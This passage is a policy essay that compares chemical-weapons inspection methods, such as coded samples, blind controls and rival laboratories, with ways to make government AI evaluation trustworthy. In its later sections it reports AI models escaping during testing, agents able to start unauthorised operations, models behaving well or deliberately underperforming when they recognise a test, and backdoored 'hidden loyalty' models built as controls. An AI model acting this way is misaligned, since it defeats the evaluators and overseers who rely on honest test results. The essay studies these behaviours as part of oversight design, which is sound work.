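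The exercises suggested that inspectors can follow a weapon through a secret site without learning its design. Hosts can cover sensitive objects and escort the inspectors, and seals can show that nobody has swapped a container between stages. But following an object doesn't prove that it was a warhead to begin with, which Norway's defence research institute (FFI, 2010) calls the initialisation problem. An information barrier can confirm that the object contains plutonium of the agreed kind, but a state that wanted to keep its real warheads could present a convincing fake. Reistad and Elbahtimy, in *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, expect that complete confidence will be impossible or very hard to reach, so some trust will still be necessary.

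Disputes over checking the equipment can also erode that trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes an account of two teams who fell out this way. The monitoring team didn't expect to have to explain why it wanted a particular check or rejected a piece of equipment. The host team expected an equal say, because a botched check could lead to a false accusation of cheating. The monitors found the hosts controlling for asking for reasons and refused to give any, so the hosts began to doubt that the monitors wanted to cooperate.

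## Chemical weapons precedents for trusted testing

A contaminated soil sample is easier to check than a nuclear warhead because inspectors can divide it among laboratories in rival countries and compare the results. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, uses this method to check that states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and forbids its 193 members to make, keep or use chemical weapons.

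Countries with a lot to hide have helped run the OPCW since its early days. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) reports that members have declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of that. Both supplied inspectors and laboratories while OPCW inspectors watched them destroy their stocks. Russia declared its destruction complete on 27 September 2017, and the United States on 7 July 2023.

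Those announcements covered only what each country had declared. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia's announcement, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed.

### What happens to a sample

The OPCW doesn't rely on a single laboratory of its own. It uses designated laboratories, national laboratories that it has approved through regular tests. A sample reaches them in stages:

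1. Inspectors collect the sample, seal it and start a custody record, which everyone who handles it must keep up. UNODA's *Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis*, which covers similar investigations by the UN, continues the record until someone destroys the sample. A broken seal or a gap in the record would reveal a chance to tamper.
2. They split the sample into eight portions, according to OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*. One goes to the inspected state, which can run its own analysis and dispute a false result.
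3. The inspectors analyse two portions on site. Their instrument separates the chemicals in a mixture, breaks up the molecules and weighs the fragments, and software helps to identify the chemicals from the pattern.
4. They keep the other five portions in case the team leader recommends analysis elsewhere. If so, the OPCW gives the samples new codes and adds a control, which contains a known chemical, and a blank, which contains none. Slides by Atas show the three going to a laboratory together.
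5. At least two laboratories analyse the material separately. The OPCW compares their reports with each other and with what it knows is in the control and the blank.

The control shows whether a laboratory misses chemicals that are present, and the blank shows whether it reports any that aren't. Both also make it harder to lie. Suppose a laboratory wants to hide a nerve agent in the real sample, and the control also contains a nerve agent. If the laboratory can't tell which sample is which, it has an even chance of reporting the control as clean by mistake, which would expose the lie.

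Using a second laboratory helps even more. Suppose the OPCW has 25 laboratories in good standing, five of which would lie to protect a certain state, and it picks two at random. The chance that both would lie is 1 in 30. The chance that it picks one that would lie and one honest laboratory is 1 in 3. Their results would then conflict, and the OPCW could send one of the remaining portions to a third laboratory.

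A control sample caused a public dispute after the Salisbury poisoning. In April 2018 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that the Swiss laboratory at Spiez had found traces of BZ, a different chemical weapon, in the samples. The OPCW replied that it had added an ingredient of BZ to the control sample to check the laboratory's work, and Spiez had correctly detected it. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that the organisation does not normally disclose which laboratories work on a case. In this case, a partial leak made a quality check look like a cover-up.

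### How a laboratory keeps its place

A laboratory needs outside accreditation before it can analyse real samples. It must also have taken at least three of the last five OPCW proficiency tests and scored three As, or two As and a B, in its last three. Atas calculates that a laboratory can miss only one planted chemical in three tests. Laboratories normally have to take a test every year. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes a test in which laboratories had 15 days to identify any suspicious chemicals in six samples.

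If a laboratory does badly, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its status. In either case, the OPCW stops sending it real samples. The rules are stricter for biomedical samples, such as blood and urine. Craig Brinkworth, who leads the Australian defence laboratory's team, says in Defence Connect's *DST pursues technology to eliminate chemical weapons* that one failed test is enough to lose that status.

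OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, with their grades since 2023. Four of the laboratories are suspended. The five Russian, Chinese and Iranian laboratories received only As, while Britain's Dstl, at Porton Down, received one B. Four laboratories, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, were the only ones whose latest grades fell short of the standard. The grades would probably have been different if the OPCW had been trying to please the American or British government.

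No state AI evaluator has to pass anything like this, although someone could set one blind tests of the same kind.

### Why military laboratories can be trusted

About 20 of the 29 laboratories have a defence or military body in their names. This is hard to avoid, because the people who know how to handle nerve agents mostly work on protecting soldiers from them. The Convention lets countries keep small amounts of the agents for this protective work.

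Dstl belongs to Britain's Ministry of Defence, so it has an obvious stake in a dispute between Britain and Russia. A foreign government doesn't have to believe that Dstl's chemists are indifferent to the outcome, because the OPCW asks them only which chemicals are in the vial and can compare their answer with one from a laboratory in a country with a motive to prove them wrong.

Porton Down has also publicly contradicted a minister in its own government. After the Salisbury attack, Boris Johnson, then the foreign secretary, suggested that its scientists were certain the nerve agent came from Russia. In April 2018 Gary Aitkenhead, Dstl's chief executive, said they had identified the agent but not where it was made. The government was using other evidence, including intelligence, to blame Russia. Because Aitkenhead's statement embarrassed Johnson, it is good evidence that Dstl's staff could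 separate a laboratory result from a political conclusion. The OPCW's laboratories later confirmed the identification of the chemical.

This protection applies only to samples that go through the system. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found in poison dart frogs. All five have designated laboratories, but the announcement came from the governments, not the OPCW. According to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, it was unclear whether they had any evidence beyond laboratory analyses of Navalny's samples. The analyses may be just as good, but a sceptical government in Brazil or India has less reason to accept them.

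### What American law holds back

The United States accepted the Convention, but a 1998 U.S. law lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection might threaten national security. The Convention contains no such exemption. It lets a country cover up secret equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, but not turn inspectors away.

The president can also reject an individual inspector as a risk to national security or to the country's "economic well-being", and the U.S. Code bars courts from reviewing the decision. Countries under nuclear inspection can reject individual inspectors too, but the power to refuse a whole inspection is more serious. It weakens the Convention even if no president uses it, because a government that suspects a secret American plant knows that the president could keep inspectors out.

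The same law's inspection rules (*22 USC 6724*) forbid sending samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The OPCW still needs two laboratories, so both would have to be American. The two that qualify are an army laboratory in Maryland and Lawrence Livermore in California, which also designs nuclear weapons. Controls and blanks would still catch careless work, but the testing would lose its main safeguard against a deliberate lie, a laboratory with different loyalties.

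The rule has a reasonable motive, since a sample from a chemical plant can reveal a company's manufacturing secrets and a foreign laboratory might pass them on. The OPCW could avoid much of that risk by choosing laboratories in countries the United States trusts. A blanket ban protects the secrets but leaves everyone else less confident in inspections of a country that once had one of the two largest chemical weapons stockpiles.

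### The inspection that nobody has requested

The Convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand that inspectors visit any site, declared or not, in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the visit only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

By July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, nobody had ever requested a challenge inspection or the related procedure for investigating an alleged attack, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members had asked for less formal missions, often by invitation, in Britain, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Ukraine. The OPCW's rules don't let its staff start an investigation themselves (OPCW, 2025).

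A country that demands an inspection takes most of the risk. It may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim innocence. The accused can also empty a small laboratory before the inspectors arrive, and may soon demand an inspection in return. These problems seem to me to explain members' reluctance to demand inspections better than a lack of suspicion does, since members have for years accused each other of breaking the Convention.

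*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria. Syria might well have obstructed the inspection, but refusing it would have been a violation of the Convention that every member could see.

Lack of practice has made the procedure less ready for use. In May 2025, 107 members had not given the OPCW the radio frequencies its inspectors would need, and 51 had not named a point of entry. Inspectors could also normally serve no more than seven years, and the OPCW complained that this made it hard to keep specialist skills. In 2024 its members agreed to let it rehire former inspectors.

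States usually take a milder step and formally request clarification. In 2021, 45 members pressed Russia about an earlier poisoning of Navalny, and Russia responded with its own questions, including some about a water bottle, according to the Arms Control Association's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*. In March 2026, the five governments that had reported epibatidine used the same procedure. Russia called the accusation "absurd insinuations" and argued that the toxin fell outside the Convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. The UK government (2026) said the OPCW's Director-General had confirmed that the Convention covered it. In May, France wrote to the OPCW about the exchange again.

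Russia has no vote on the Executive Council. In November 2026 it failed to win a seat for the fourth time running, losing to Poland and Estonia. Its envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that states with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the seats. Important decisions need a two-thirds majority, so a group that size could block them by voting together. The members had voted freely, but Moscow can now use the result as another argument for rejecting the Council's decisions.

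### The removal of José Bustani

Inspectors need protection from powerful members as well as from the states they inspect. The Convention forbids the OPCW's staff to take instructions from any government. That rule did not protect its first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, whom member states voted to remove in 2002 at the urging of the United States.

In May 2000, a year before José Bustani's first term as director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons ended, the members reappointed him by acclamation. On 21 March 2002 the United States asked the Executive Council to call for his resignation. The motion needed 28 votes but got 17, with five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special session of all the members, who dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. In the Council, abstentions had the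 same effect as votes against the motion. They didn't count in the special session, so members' reluctance to take sides no longer protected him.

The US government complained about Bustani's management of the OPCW. The OPCW later said that some members had doubts in 2000 and reappointed him only because there was no other candidate. Bustani replied that it had taken just two months to find his successor. He has long maintained that the real reason for his removal was Iraq. He was trying to bring the country into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the Bush administration was making its case for war. The timing fits his account but doesn't prove it, and some of the complaints about his management may have been sincere.

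He took the OPCW to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision and that its head was not an ordinary member of staff (ILO Administrative Tribunal, *Judgment No. 2232*). The tribunal rejected these arguments and set the dismissal aside on 16 July 2003 (Stanič, 2004). It reasoned that an official whom governments could dismiss at will would be open to political pressure. The legal commentary *Casenote* treats the ruling as bold because it overruled the organisation's whole membership.

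The ruling came almost 15 months after the dismissal. By then the OPCW had a new head and the United States had invaded Iraq. Bustani received damages but was not reinstated. A future Director-General could take some comfort from the judgment, but would also remember how quickly the largest contributor had secured his removal. Still, Bustani had more protection than Collin Burns, whom American officials pushed out of CAISI within days.

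The United States also has financial leverage over the OPCW. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American dues. Its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December, and work to destroy banned munitions in Syria might have to stop. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) also reports that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The arrears may be unrelated to any OPCW finding, but inspectors still can't work without funding.

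### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. A week later, before the OPCW's fact-finding team had reached the site, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government targets in response. Three of the OPCW's most influential members had therefore staked their reputations on the team's findings, as had Russia and Syria, which accused the rebels of staging the attack.

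The OPCW team's final report on Douma, on 1 March 2019, concluded that the attackers had probably used chlorine. Two months later a website published an internal assessment by an OPCW inspector, Ian Henderson, of the two gas cylinders at the scene. He thought someone had more likely placed them there by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. A second inspector objected that the OPCW had overstated the chemical and medical evidence for chlorine. At a meeting that Russia organised at the UN in January 2020, its envoy alleged that the OPCW had suppressed information, let a member state interfere and kept most of the experts who had visited Douma out of the drafting (summary circulated by the United Nations, 2020).

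The OPCW hired outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) does not name the two men, but it describes Henderson as a minor helper who was never on the team and had not seen much of its evidence. He had ignored an instruction not to contact outsiders and had given secret material to university professors. The second inspector was on the team but never left its command post in Damascus. He had agreed in writing to the interim report, then left the OPCW in August 2018, before most of the analysis. The investigators could not establish who had leaked the assessment.

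These findings weaken the two men's claim to speak for the team, but they don't show that Henderson was wrong about the cylinders, since the investigation was about confidentiality, not engineering. They also reflect only the OPCW's side, partly because both men refused to cooperate.

Fernando Arias, then Director-General, said he had left Henderson's assessment out of the report because it pointed to who was responsible, which the team had no authority to decide (SABC News). This explanation is only partly convincing. The team had consulted three outside experts, in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy, so studying the cylinders was evidently within its authority.

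A separate OPCW team, with the authority to assign blame, later investigated the same attack. In January 2023 it found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team had identified by name. It also considered whether the scene had been staged and found that the evidence didn't support this. The team's finding is much stronger than Henderson's assessment because it had far more evidence, including later interviews and new modelling. But the team worked for the organisation whose earlier report was in dispute, and Syria had refused to let it in. Syria's government has since changed, and in June 2025 the new authorities signed an agreement giving OPCW staff the legal protection they need to work there (OPCW, 2025). Inspectors may yet be able to test the finding on the ground.

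Coded samples and rival laboratories could do little to prevent this quarrel. They can establish which chemicals were in a piece of concrete, but people still have to judge whether those traces came from a chlorine attack and how a cylinder ended up on a bed, and the OPCW had no blind controls for those judgements. It would have done better to publish Henderson's assessment alongside its reasons for rejecting it. Readers could then have compared the two arguments, and Russia would have had less to reveal.

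## Which institutional separations address which conflict

A military interest can distort a state's AI testing at five points: the choice of what to test, the access testers get, the danger threshold, the interpretation of the results and the decision about what to publish. None of the reforms now under discussion protects all five. Several keep the armed forces out at one point but give an AI company or another government more influence there.

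### A protected head and budget

American officials pushed Collin Burns out of CAISI within days, and British ministers can rename or move AISI without passing a law. A statute could make both harder by giving the evaluator a head with a fixed term, a budget that its parent department can't cut, and the right to choose its own tests. Britain's public auditor already has much of this protection. The head of the National Audit Office serves a single ten-year term, and only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can remove them early. A commission of MPs, not the Treasury, examines the office's budget.

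A law like this would mainly protect the choice of tests and the interpretation of results. It should reassure voters and parliaments, and probably allies, but the Chinese government would still see the evaluator as an arm of the British state.

It also wouldn't give evaluators any models to test unless it required companies to provide them. In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would create this requirement, but the bill would put the evaluation programme in the Energy Department, which also makes nuclear weapons. That would solve the access problem but recreate the mix of roles that Congress tried to end when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission.

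Ilott and Leung hoped for a law when they ran Britain's AISI. The AI minister now promises to "legislate wherever necessary", but the measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) concern cyber defence and incident reporting, not AISI's independence.

In the United States, fixed terms do little to protect an evaluator's independence if the president can dismiss its members before their terms end. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will badly erode neutral oversight by federal agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to dismiss members of an independent commission.

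Independence also has drawbacks. Burnham read AISI's letter to MPs within about a day of receiving it, and an evaluator at arm's length from Downing Street might wait longer for attention. Protection against dismissal also makes an incompetent head harder to remove.

### Publishing, with redactions that someone can check

A duty to publish would address disclosure, where CAISI's record is weakest. Senator Budd asked the White House for something close to this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues more broadly that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement.

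Some information would have to stay secret, so the details of the exemption matter more than the duty itself. The most useful provision would require the evaluator to disclose each redaction and whether its conclusions depend on what is missing. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has terms like this with Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. This rule lets readers detect when evidence is withheld, which is necessary for Milgrom's result about withheld evidence to hold.

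In the same report, Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and even this limited exemption covered most of the best evidence. A government would cite national security, which can be interpreted at least as broadly. Someone outside the evaluator's chain of command therefore needs the power to read the redacted material and overrule the redaction. Britain already has a senior judge who oversees GCHQ's decisions about software flaws, and Parliament could extend that judge's oversight to AISI's redactions.

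Each review would take time, perhaps weeks, and a new model may lead the field for only a few months. Companies that give AISI access voluntarily might also share less if they expected it to be made public. The public would gain most. A rival government would get a list of what was missing, which is more than it has now but gives it little to rely on.

### Taking the threshold away from the user

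Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA sets the danger threshold, though it has its own uses for models that can hack. Starr's view that society should decide which risks to accept suggests a different arrangement, in which a civilian department or Congress would set the threshold, the NSA would advise, and an evaluator with no say over the threshold would run the tests.

The civilian body would depend on the NSA's advice, because few other people know what a given score would mean in a real attack. NIST depended on the NSA in the same way for Dual_EC_DRBG and accepted advice it couldn't judge. The civilian body would therefore need some experts of its own and a written record of what the NSA recommended. Two bodies can also deadlock while a company waits to release its model.

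A simpler safeguard would work even if the NSA kept the job. The agency could add a long random string to the secret threshold, so that nobody could find the number by trying every candidate, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the result. An evaluator could do the same for its test questions. If a congressional committee suspected officials of moving the threshold, it could ask for the number and the string and check them against the fingerprint. A match would prove that the threshold hadn't changed, though not that it was sensible. Only the committee's members would see the number, so foreigners would have to take their word for it.

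### Assessors whom the Pentagon already pays

Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would bring outside experts into the NSA's process. The candidates are federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. They have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. Liu accepts that the extra step takes time and money but thinks this is manageable, because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

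Those contracts are also the weakness, because a centre whose main customer is the Pentagon has a reason to share the Pentagon's view of what matters. Liu concludes that the centres have no stake in whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, which is right only about commercial stakes. A centre's staff would probably catch an honest mistake in the NSA's tests, but they are less likely to object to a bias that the whole defence establishment shares. Companies and Congress might well find the centres' verdicts more credible than the NSA's alone, but Beijing would have no reason to.

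### A clearinghouse that chooses the auditor

AI companies mostly pick their own outside testers, and a tester who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. In the clearinghouse memo, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body to remove that incentive. It would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. They compare this with the auditing of public companies' accounts, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors.

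This plan would help with access and with the interpretation of results. Neither a company nor an official could choose a sympathetic tester, and an official who wanted to influence the tests would have to pressure many firms instead of one office. The plan is weaker against a determined company or government. Because it is voluntary, a developer with something to hide can stay out. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, exposed to the same political pressure that led Garcia and Siegel Singh to look beyond federal agencies. An official who can withdraw a firm's accreditation could use that power to influence its tests without directing them.

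Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a similar arrangement for Britain, in which AISI would help define the requirements for testing AI in critical national infrastructure and the UK Accreditation Service would certify firms that met them. They want domestic firms to do this work because some uses need "sovereign assurance". That is sensible for a British power station, but a firm that depends on British government contracts would do little to reassure a foreign reader.

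### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators have recently gained better access than most governments have. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access like an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides whether a passage falls into one.

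OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's earlier contract terms, printed in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything.

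*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains why evaluators need this access. Tests of the finished model come too late to catch problems during development, which is when the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's servers began. Much of the risk also lies in how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can measure by prompting a model from outside. A state evaluator that gets a model shortly before launch sees very little of its development or of the company's monitoring and responses.

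These evaluators have published findings unfavorable to their hosts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto that review but made no redactions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

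*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto, and METR's later reviews are hard to reconcile with the claim that it can't be a check at all. The point about authority still holds, because METR has so far criticised Anthropic's arguments without forcing it to delay a product, and Anthropic could end the arrangement if METR did force a delay.

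Embedded evaluators help with the military conflict because they see the model without going through a defence ministry or security agency. METR might independently learn of a finding that the NSA would rather keep quiet. But the companies that host evaluators sell to armed forces, and some evaluators have government customers of their own. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes Accenture as helping both governments and businesses deploy AI. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

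Money is less of a problem for METR than for CAISSI. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in six months, roughly seven times CAISSI's annual budget, though they may spread the payments over several years. Security is a harder problem for METR than money. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive but calls both incidents near-misses. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for foreign intelligence services, and a nonprofit can't defend itself the way GCHQ can.

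An evaluator that works in several companies can at least compare them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and no government has published anything comparable. The report concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation, but not one that would survive a serious effort to stop it.

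Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Public money would make METR less dependent on its hosts' goodwill, but it would also give the state a way to influence METR, so the conditions attached to the money would matter a great deal.

### The European AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a legal power to examine models, which neither AISI nor CAISSI has. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. This changes the access problem for models on sale in Europe.

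The European Commission has no army or signals intelligence agency, but it funds military research through the European Defence Fund. EU member states have armies, and some have AI companies they want to see succeed. The Commission therefore has a military interest, though a weaker one than the British or American government has. An American company might also suspect it of a commercial bias toward European competitors.

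The EU AI Office's reach is limited. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for defence, and some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers the kind of testing in which American models escaped in 2026. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over those escapes, which may soon settle the question. A company can also delay its European launch or never launch there. If Washington kept a model for its own agencies, the AI Office would have no sale to restrict.

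Among existing bodies, the AI Office could probably satisfy the widest range of governments. But it has to follow legal procedure, which is slow, and any action it takes against an American company would likely start a dispute with Washington.

### Inspectors who answer to many governments

A new international inspectorate is the only design on the list meant to address a rival's distrust directly. It could take most of its rules from the nuclear and chemical precedents. It would employ its own inspectors, accept tips from intelligence agencies but give them no information in return, and have a governing board too broad for one government to control.

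Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how such inspectors could interview researchers, receive reports from whistleblowers and watch a developer's own staff run the tests. They also want countries to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors learn less about unrelated activities. A government that put its weapons research in the same building as its civilian AI could use that research as an excuse to keep inspectors out.

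The obstacles to an international inspectorate are large. China and the United States would have to admit foreigners to some of their most valuable companies. Most people who know how to test a frontier model already work for those companies or for a government that competes with them, so the inspectorate might have to borrow staff, as UNSCOM did. The OPCW's budget crisis shows that a big contributor can stop inspections by not paying. No government has put forward a draft treaty for a body like this, and the Geneva summit's published priorities don't include one.

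### What a second tester adds

Many of these designs add another tester. A second opinion probably helps, but how much it helps depends on what the testers have in common.

Suppose two testers each reach the wrong verdict 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons. The chance that both are wrong about the same model is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases the same pressure makes both of them wrong, perhaps because one government has asked both to protect an ability it wants to use. In the other 95% they err independently, as before. The chance that both are wrong is

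0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6%.

Adding more testers under the same pressure barely helps, since even with ten, the chance that all are wrong is still 5%. It is better to replace one of the original two allies with an outsider, even a less skilled one. Suppose the outsider is wrong 20% of the time but isn't under that pressure. The remaining tester is wrong 14.5% of the time, so the chance that both are wrong is 14.5% × 20%, or 2.9%, about half the risk with the original pair. But the new pair would disagree in about 29% of cases, compared with 17% for the two allies, and someone would have to settle those disputes.

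The 5% figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one for AI evaluators. But AISI and CAISSI do share some pressures. Most of the models they want come from the same few American companies. The White House's request in September 2026 showed that one government can affect what both of them see. When the Cabinet Office announced in October that AISI was testing the latest models, it said this followed work with AI developers "and the US Government".

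A joint report from the two institutes therefore protects well against careless mistakes but poorly against a shared interest. The same applies, less strongly, to the ten members of the international network. One tester from outside the alliance would do more to check an American verdict on an American model than several allied testers would.

### Borrowing the inspectors' tools

Chemical weapons inspectors get useful work from laboratories they don't trust by hiding control samples among the real ones and sending portions to rival laboratories. Similar checks are possible for AI, and some already exist.

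The nearest thing to a control sample is a model with a planted fault. Lamerton and Roger made several when they trained hidden loyalties into Qwen. A referee could give each evaluator a batch of models, some with planted faults and some without, and check which faults it finds. If the batch had ten planted faults and the pass mark were eight, an evaluator that normally finds 90% of such faults would pass 93% of the time, and one that finds only half would pass about 5% of the time.

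Such an exercise measures a tester's skill. To catch a tester that is able but unwilling, the referee would have to give it the control alongside a real model and make the two hard to tell apart. Testers can easily recognise a frontier model by its style and ability, so the best control would be a copy of the real model with a fault added. Only the developer, or an evaluator working inside the company, could make that copy.

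Splitting a sample between testers is in one way easier with a model than with soil, because a copied model is identical to the original and testing doesn't use it up. Anyone can already copy Chinese models whose weights are public, which is why AISI could check CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2. But a copy of a closed frontier model's weights is worth far more than half a jar of contaminated soil, because it is the whole product. Several testers would have to send their questions to one guarded copy.

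An American and a Chinese institute could also each write half of a hacking test and keep it secret until the day of the test. Neither could then choose only tasks that suited its own country's companies, and no developer could train its model on the full set.

Guarding the copy is a job for secure hardware, which would work much like the information barrier that Britain and Norway built for warheads. Modern chips can set aside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that runs only approved code and hides its contents even from the machine's owner. A test would go roughly like this:

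1. The developer loads the encrypted model, and the tester loads the encrypted questions.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the model and the code and signs it with a key stored in the hardware.
3. It runs the test and releases only what both sides agreed to, perhaps just whether the score was above the threshold.
4. After the model's release, the chips that run it produce fingerprints of their own. If these match, the public is using the model that the evaluator tested.

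Scher and Thiergart considered the basic version nearly solved in theory but weren't sure that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded state. When they wrote, Nvidia's version worked on only one processor at a time, and Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks.

It also matters who supplies the verification hardware. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the US government could give Nvidia a defence contract to design this hardware and compel the company to prioritise the work. That might be the fastest route, but Chinese inspectors would have to trust a chip that Nvidia designed for the Pentagon.

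Mathematical proof can replace some of the trust placed in hardware. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given answer. The proof multiplies the cost of an answer by 70 to 95, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

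Spot checks would make these proofs affordable. Suppose a developer under test secretly lets a tamer model write 5% of 10,000 answers. Once the developer has handed over all the answers, the tester demands proofs for 100 chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the 100 is fake is over 99%. The proofs would cost about as much as 7,000 to 9,500 ordinary answers, so the whole test would cost less than twice as much as before.

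Other checks don't depend on a test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) analyses more than 20 of them and sorts them into six layers, each with a way to meet every part of the verification goal. One layer relies on chips that start up only with approved software and then certify what they ran. A state that distrusted the other side's chips could rely more on another layer.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

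IAEA inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth to pick up traces of undeclared uranium. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that permitted and forbidden computations at an AI data centre leave no physical traces that would tell them apart. Nuclear material accounting doesn't carry over either, because stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the stock 8 kg short, while copying a model leaves the original in place. A state could submit one model for testing and secretly run another, and every test result would still be accurate for the model it submitted.

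Models also change at a pace no inspectorate has had to match. A sample of sarin is still sarin when it reaches a second laboratory, but developers often alter a model between the outside tests and its release, and even a tiny alteration changes the fingerprint completely. Scher and Thiergart suggest secure records that would show how far the released version had moved from the tested one, though these would not cover the software around the model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so a verdict can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

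Unlike a laboratory sample, an AI model may know it is being tested. AISI suspected this of the newer Claude models that attacked less often in its replays. Secure hardware would certify a result even if the model had behaved well, or deliberately done badly, only because it recognised the test. Scher and Thiergart think that proving a test has drawn out everything a model can do "may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI systems". Embedded evaluators have some advantage because they can watch a model doing ordinary work as well as under test.

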